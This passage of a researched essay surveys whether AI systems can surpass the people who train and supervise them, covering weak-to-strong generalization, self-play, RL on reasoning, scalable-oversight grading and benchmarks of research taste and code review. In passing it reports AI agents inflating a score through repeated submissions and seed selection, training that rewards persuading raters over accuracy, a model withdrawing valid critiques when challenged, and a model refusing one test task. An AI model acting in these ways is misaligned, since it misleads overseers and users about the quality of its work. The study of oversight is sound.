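2. That model labelled new examples, making many mistakes.
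3. They trained GPT-4 on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on correct labels.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the well-taught GPT-4 the badly taught one had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (well-taught model − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the well-taught model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the well-taught model. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

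On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weaker teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Its earlier training had already taught it much about such tasks, so it needed the teacher's labels mostly to identify which task to do. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher. But when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

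This method fails when the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with the task. On the chatbot task, students with much weaker teachers improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the teacher has to be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues also warn that abilities no human has may be harder to draw out than the ones they tested, because GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well.

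Later methods, such as the one in *Trust Functions* (2026), try to work out which of the teacher's labels to believe. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods for a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

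That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried different random seeds and kept the best. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

Training can even work without human labels. Wen and colleagues trained a model on its own consistent labels, and it beat human annotators at telling blog authors apart. They also used this method to help train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. However, the scores came from another Anthropic model that predicts ratings, so any errors in that model affect the comparison.

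Relying on consistency to find the truth is also risky. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models to sort statements from a fact-checking website into true and false. Most methods instead sorted them by political leaning, which is also consistent. Training on easy questions with known answers did not work reliably either, nor did combining the two approaches.

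### Learning from outcomes

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. In each position, a tree search guided by its neural network usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The network was then trained to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger. Samuel had used the same idea with a far smaller model and far fewer games.

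AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is direct evidence against the newer claim, at least for a game.

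A system can learn from outcomes only if there is a reliable way to tell success from failure and its attempts sometimes succeed. Go meets both conditions because every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random. This method can also leave a system weak in situations that never come up in practice. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it did not learn from those games to defend against the ring trick.

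### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train reasoning models in a related way. They begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and have it attempt problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives the model new abilities, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

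Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

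They concluded that RL had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. But learning from a stronger model's solutions extended it.

The usual training formula explains part of this. The model attempts a problem several times, earning a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

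with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, the top is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is about 0.16%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by showing models a teacher's solutions to about 20 very hard problems before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models surpassed their base models, but because a teacher supplied the missing ideas, this isn't evidence that a model can surpass its teacher.

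The best evidence that RL can create something new comes from an experiment with an artificial language. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught a small transformer rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then had it reduce long strings to a single letter. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had developed shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and reused them across problems.

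The comparison somewhat favors RL, because the researchers made the step-by-step solutions to the harder problems too long for the space allowed. The base model may have been able to do every step but run out of space. Still, the shortcuts were valid and nobody had taught them, and the researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

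Other studies suggest that this depends on what the model has already learned. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL became good at separate mathematical skills but mostly failed to combine them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL produced new combinations of skills once earlier training had taught the model each one. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards through a problem. RL improved the strategy they had but did not teach them the other one.

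Two studies from autumn 2026 complicate the idea that RL only reveals old abilities. In one, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL fixed 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is weaker support for Yue and colleagues than it seems, because these were easy problems that the base model already solved about 24% of the time. In another of the study's experiments, much longer training brought better formatting and a modest gain in reasoning.

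Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt, compared with 18.4% with the substitutions and 19.3% for the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

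Each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, so this result doesn't mean that 96% of the ability was old and 4% new. The experiment also counts against the simplest version of the "old abilities" view, on which RL just strengthens the base model's existing preferences. Strengthening them directly brought no gain on these problems, and substituting the base model's first choice at the same positions recovered much less than substituting the trained model's. With 256 attempts, though, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so RL had apparently made the model's attempts less varied.

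The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would solve everything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing from its training either, because a player who picks at random among 250 moves has a nonzero chance, about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, of playing any particular sequence of 75 good ones. Anyone who claims that RL adds no abilities therefore has to specify a number of attempts. At a few hundred attempts, the evidence suggests that short training on ordinary problems adds little, while longer training can build new procedures out of steps the model already has. Most of these experiments used small models, so they provide little evidence about the limits of leading models.

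Even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right, AI systems might still surpass the people who train them. A base model learns from millions of people, and a correct solution it finds once in 1,000 attempts may be one that none of them wrote down.

### Grading answers that no expert could give

Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise a right answer, and so does showing that a system has surpassed every expert. In mathematics, a proof checker can check answers. In July 2024, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which only five human contestants had managed.

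AlphaProof wrote its proof for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. It had also learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking which of its attempts were valid proofs.

Lean would check a proof of an unsolved problem in the same way, so nobody has to be able to find a proof to grade one. People do have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. But reading a statement is usually much easier than discovering its proof. Few other subjects allow claims to be stated so exactly.

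Real outcomes can be used to judge a wider range of skills. A spectator who doesn't understand AlphaGo Zero's moves can still count its wins, and a forecaster's probabilities can be scored once the outcomes are known. But a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until then, and a single good result may follow a bad decision by luck.

Consistency checks are faster, but they can reveal errors and can't confirm that answers are correct. If a system answers each question twice, in different words, and the two answers contradict each other 10% of the time, at least 5% of all its answers must be wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because the check misses cases where the system gives the same wrong answer twice.

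Experts can also help to grade a question that none of them could answer. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each from a different specialty. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose picking one of the four specialists at random and asking only whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. A "no" rules out one answer. Over many such cases with K options, if the system avoids the excluded answer in a share q of them, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

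(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 95%, the estimate is 85%. This is because a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the excluded option, so the specialists miss two errors for every one they catch.

This method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary grading, where A is the system's accuracy. Here that is about 3.4 times as many. It also magnifies the experts' mistakes. If 2% of their exclusions are wrong, a perfect system will appear to score 94%. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, with a specialist for each, so it can't grade something like a mathematical proof.

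### Human choices in the data, the goal and the test

One can object that people still did the essential part. They set the Olympiad problems, translated them for AlphaProof and built Lean. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and decided what counts as winning. Samuel based his rebuttal of Wiener on the same observation.

Human influence can also be hard to see. Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, points out that photographers centre their subjects and that pictures of cups on the web often show the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures learns these habits even if nobody labels them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe five levels of independence, ranging from models whose every answer is judged by people to models whose tasks, surroundings and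 rewards all develop along with them. They treat the last level as an ideal and expect people to supply goals, starting data, tools and audits even there.

All this is a good reason not to say that a system taught itself from nothing, but it doesn't support the claim that a system can't surpass the people who train it. Choosing a goal doesn't limit how well anyone can reach it, just as writing the rules of Go didn't limit how well the game could be played.

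The objection is stronger when the goal is human approval. Raters can recognise a better joke or essay than they could write, so a system trained on their ratings may well write better than they do. Once raters can't tell which of two answers is better, training may reward whatever persuades them. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which models became more convincing to people without becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues describe a similar danger when a model and its automatic grader adapt to each other, because the scores can keep rising while the work gets no better.

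To find out whether such a system has surpassed the people who trained it, an evaluator needs a measure that played no part in the training. For example, if the system learned to give medical advice from doctors' ratings, a trial could compare how patients fare with its advice and with the doctors' advice.

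## Choosing research directions and checking others' work

Many people who expect AI to outperform its teachers at the tasks it is given still think that people will supply the vision and taste, choose the tasks, supervise the work and judge the results. According to *Taste Is Not a Moat*, technology commentators had mostly converged on this view by 2026. *Taste Is Not a “New” Core Skill* names Greg Brockman and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who had expressed it.

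Some claims that AI can't match human judgment are only about the present. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that people have an advantage "for now" in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI can't yet tell which companies are worth investing in, according to Axios' *AI's taste test*. The title of *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* claims the limit is permanent.

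"Taste" and "supervision" cover at least four skills, and a system could be good at one and bad at another:

- choosing a problem worth solving;
- designing experiments and learning from their results;
- judging proposals;
- checking finished work for mistakes.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a small language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports a score. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains little from being a better programmer. The model under test then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Its final score comes from test data it never sees.

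Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same coding agent and the same 40 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

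The main measure is the compute multiplier, the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert reaches their final score after 40 hours and the model reached the same score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.7 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6, but both of their intervals include 1, so these two models may be no better than the experts.

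The intervals are wide mainly because there were only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them. They also treat the experts' best attempts as fixed. With about three experts per task, a different group could easily have set a higher or lower standard, so the true uncertainty is larger. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and the model might have done better with an equal budget.

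The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and about every 3 months after, but their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. On the scale used for final scores, a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 averaged only 1.14.

The two measures can differ because researchers usually improve a solution quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.5 after 4 hours, 0.8 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40 hours.

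| Model's final score | Time the expert needed to reach it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 40 hours | 40/40 = 1 |

Going from 0.8 to 1 is a smaller gain in score than going from 0.5 to 0.8, but it raises the multiplier by a factor of 4 instead of 2.5. Steady progress in final scores can therefore look like an acceleration once models get close to the experts. The multiplier is the relevant figure for a laboratory that is short of chips, but the final score matters more to someone who wants results that people could not get at all.

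The experiments were not very original, though forty hours on one chip probably leaves little room for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions, along with the experts' solutions, with the published literature. It found no completely new component in either group, so this is no evidence that people are more inventive.

The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it harder to tell a real improvement from luck. If a researcher tries ten changes that have no effect, the best of the ten runs will still score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

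### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the ground truth is what experienced researchers thought of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

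Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, which served as the estimate of human accuracy. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The 77% figure comes from clear cases that the researchers had discussed. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time and information to form a considered opinion.

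With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and probably more because many proposals appear in several pairs. The 17-point gap is therefore likely real, but its size is uncertain.

Part of the gap seems to come from models misunderstanding the criterion. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only 4 of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, which is well below chance. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

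### Predicting a journal's tier from an idea

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used decisions that journals had already made instead of collecting new opinions. They took 120 recent management research articles, 30 from each of four journal tiers, and reduced each to a short pitch giving the research question and the theory behind it but no methods or results. The task was to say which tier the article came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

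| Who judged the pitches | Correct |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on 4,479 labelled pitches | 59.2% |

The majority vote is a fairly weak form of collective judgement, because it covers only the 89 pitches with a clear winner and each pitch had about three votes. A lead of 17.6 points for a very small model is still large. In seven other social sciences, where Gong and colleagues had no human baseline, the best trained model scored between 55% and 85.5%.

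The frontier models' low scores understate their ability to judge pitches. When three of them had to pick the higher-tier pitch from a pair, they were right 74–79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They could evidently rank ideas but could not place the boundaries between tiers. The experts had the same difficulty, since they hardly agreed on tiers but agreed moderately on order. Training raised GPT-4.1's score on pairs from 76% to 84.3% and its score on the four tiers from about chance to 55%, so much of what it learned was probably how to use the labels.

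The frontier models also rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. This fits the argument in *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* that taste consists mainly of rejecting things, and that companies won't sell a model that finds most of its users' ideas intolerable. The essay describes how Fable 5.2 found five flaws in a draft of it and withdrew all five when challenged.

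However, a commercial reason not to build something doesn't make it impossible to build. A few thousand examples were enough to train a model to reject ideas. Across the eight fields, the best trained models recognised 69% of the lowest-tier pitches, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether a journal's tier measures quality

Gong and colleagues call the tier an institutional proxy, not "ground-truth quality". Editors saw the whole article, so a good idea with disappointing results may have ended up in a minor journal. All 120 ideas had led to a published article, so the test did not measure the ability to tell a publishable idea from one that a researcher should abandon, which is a large part of taste.

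A model could also predict the tier from a shortcut, such as a topic or style of theory currently popular in leading journals. In one of the study's checks, the researchers cut the pitches down to a brief statement of the idea. The trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, apparently because it had relied on details of the longer text. In another check, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent ones, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Some of what counts as a top-tier idea therefore changes within a few years.

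Citations are also hard to interpret. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citation speed may itself be a flawed measure of good research.

The journal study is thus good evidence that a cheap model, given a research idea, can predict the decisions of a field's journals better than individual editors can, but weak evidence about which ideas are worth pursuing.

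### Why the verdicts differ

| Test | What counts as right | People | Best untrained model | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The measured result of the experiments | 1 (best expert) | 2.3 | Not tested |
| TASTE | The preference of an experienced researcher | 77% | 60% | Not tested |
| Journal tiers in management | The tier of the journal that published the article | 41.6% | 38.8% | 59.2% |

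In this table, "untrained" means that nobody had trained the model specifically for the test.

Each test's ground truth limits what it can show. TasteVal can record that a model did better than every expert, but TASTE can't, because it treats the researchers' own preferences as the correct answers. The journal study can show that a model beat individual editors, but not that it beat the field as a whole, because the tier reflects the decisions of many editors and reviewers.

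The studies also differed in how they elicited the models' abilities. Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. In the journal study, more reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, but training moved models from below the experts to well above them. TASTE's 92 pairs are too few for such training, so its result applies only to models that had to work out the researchers' preferences from instructions.

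Feedback speed may matter most. In TasteVal, scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it could correct a bad idea. A model that judges a proposal or a pitch gets one try and no feedback on whether it was right.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts' results came from the version with scores, so their performance might have fallen just as much without them. Still, most of the important research questions resemble the version without scores.

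### Choosing the problem

None of these tests required a model to find a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn include this skill in their definition of research taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem. To forecast AI progress from their results, they have to assume that the skills they did not measure improve as fast as the ones they did.

Anthropic tested a smaller choice, what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken what turned out to be a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

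These figures show progress between models, but they don't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which lowers the human score just as adversarial filtering lowers a model's. A fair comparison would use random moments, including ones where the researcher was right and the model might have chosen a worse direction.

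How people use AI is even weaker evidence of its ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers. Researchers may do the planning themselves because they enjoy it, because it is their job, or because agents do it badly.

A direct test would have people and AI each propose problems, then assign the problems to research teams that don't know who proposed them. It would need a lot of problems, because a few successes account for much of the value of research. If one problem in 50 leads to something important, a set of 40 has a 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% chance of containing no such problem, so one side could easily win by luck. The results might also take years, by which time the models would be obsolete.

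### Checking finished work

AI's ability to check work is easier to test, because an evaluator can use work with known mistakes. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on earlier changes to its code and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

This shows that an AI reviewer can add to human review, since people had let these bugs through. It doesn't show whether the AI or the people review better. The sample leaves out every bug that people caught in time, so they score zero by definition. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms.

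A test with planted errors avoids the first problem, but it has to count false alarms too. Imagine 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 950 (5%) |
| AI | 45 of 50 (90%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |

The AI catches five more errors, but someone who relies on it has to examine 237 more sound results. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm an overlooked error does. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. An error the evaluator could think of may be easier to find than one nobody expected, and famous mistakes may have appeared in a model's training data.

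TasteVal contains a partial example of AI checking AI. A model audited every run for cheating, such as training on data meant only for validation, and people confirmed each case it flagged. This removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the model missed. To find that, people would have had to check a random sample of the runs it cleared.

Measuring how often an AI reviewer agrees with human reviewers is a poor substitute for testing whether it finds known errors. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement about the quality of papers was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI reviewer that often disagrees with one human reviewer may therefore be no worse than a second human reviewer.

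People also check AI's work while it is under way. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September 2026 report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This suggests that the agents still needed supervision on longer tasks, but some might have succeeded without it. OpenAI could find out by rerunning a random sample of the tasks with nobody intervening.

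### Ability and authority

OpenAI also reports that its people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. A test could compare people with AI at predicting which ideas will work or which systems will cause harm. But whoever decides to deploy a system also needs the authority to do so and must answer for the consequences.

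Test scores cannot determine who should have the right to decide. A company can leave the decision with people after AI has become better at making it, or hand it to AI while AI is still worse. "People will supervise AI" may therefore be an accurate description of a company's rules even if the AI is more able than the people supervising it.

Ng and Ng argue in *Human in the loop* that accountability stays with the person who accepts an AI's work, because the machine faces no consequences if the work is wrong. They compare that person to a chef who has to approve a finished dish but can't tell by tasting it what went into the pot. They conclude that reviewers must examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgement their own.

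That requirement again depends on ability, since a person can have the authority to reject a result without being able to tell that it is wrong. Speed matters too. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and a reviewer under pressure to keep up may start approving changes unread. An organisation that relies on human supervision can test it by planting errors in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewer finds in the time normally allowed.
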